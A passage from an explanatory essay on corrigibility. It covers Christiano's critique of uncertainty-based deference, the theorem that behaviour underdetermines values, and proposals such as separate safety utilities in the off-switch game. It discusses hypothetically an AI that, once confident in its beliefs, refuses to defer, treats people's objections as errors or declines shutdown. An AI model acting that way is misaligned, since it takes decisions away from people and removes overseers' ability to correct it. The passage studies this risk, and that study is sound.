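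Paul Christiano thought this missed why people wanted deference. They hoped that if an AI accepted correction, they wouldn't have to solve the problem of learning human values exactly. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty alone can't achieve this, because the AI's eventual behavior depends on what it concludes after seeing all the evidence. Christiano reported Russell's view that cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that the best available account of human values is always good enough to act on. Christiano found this mostly plausible if the approach only has to work for a short time, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

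The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If an AI's final beliefs about what people want are right, its refusal to defer does no harm except to take a decision out of their hands. If those beliefs are wrong, the AI will be confidently mistaken and will treat people's objections as errors. The theorem about planners and reward functions makes the second case hard to rule out. Even complete evidence about people's behaviour fits false accounts of what they want, so an AI could learn all it can from that evidence and still be wrong.

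Developers could instead give an AI a reason to accept shutdown that doesn't depend on ignorance. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of separate utilities and proves that they guarantee deference in a version of the off-switch game. An AI might also learn that people value having the final say. If Alice values deciding for herself at 2, then asking her is worth 42 and booking without asking is worth 40, even if Rob knows she will say yes. But this works only if Rob has learned that preference correctly, and an AI that has misjudged what people want may also have misjudged how much they value deciding.
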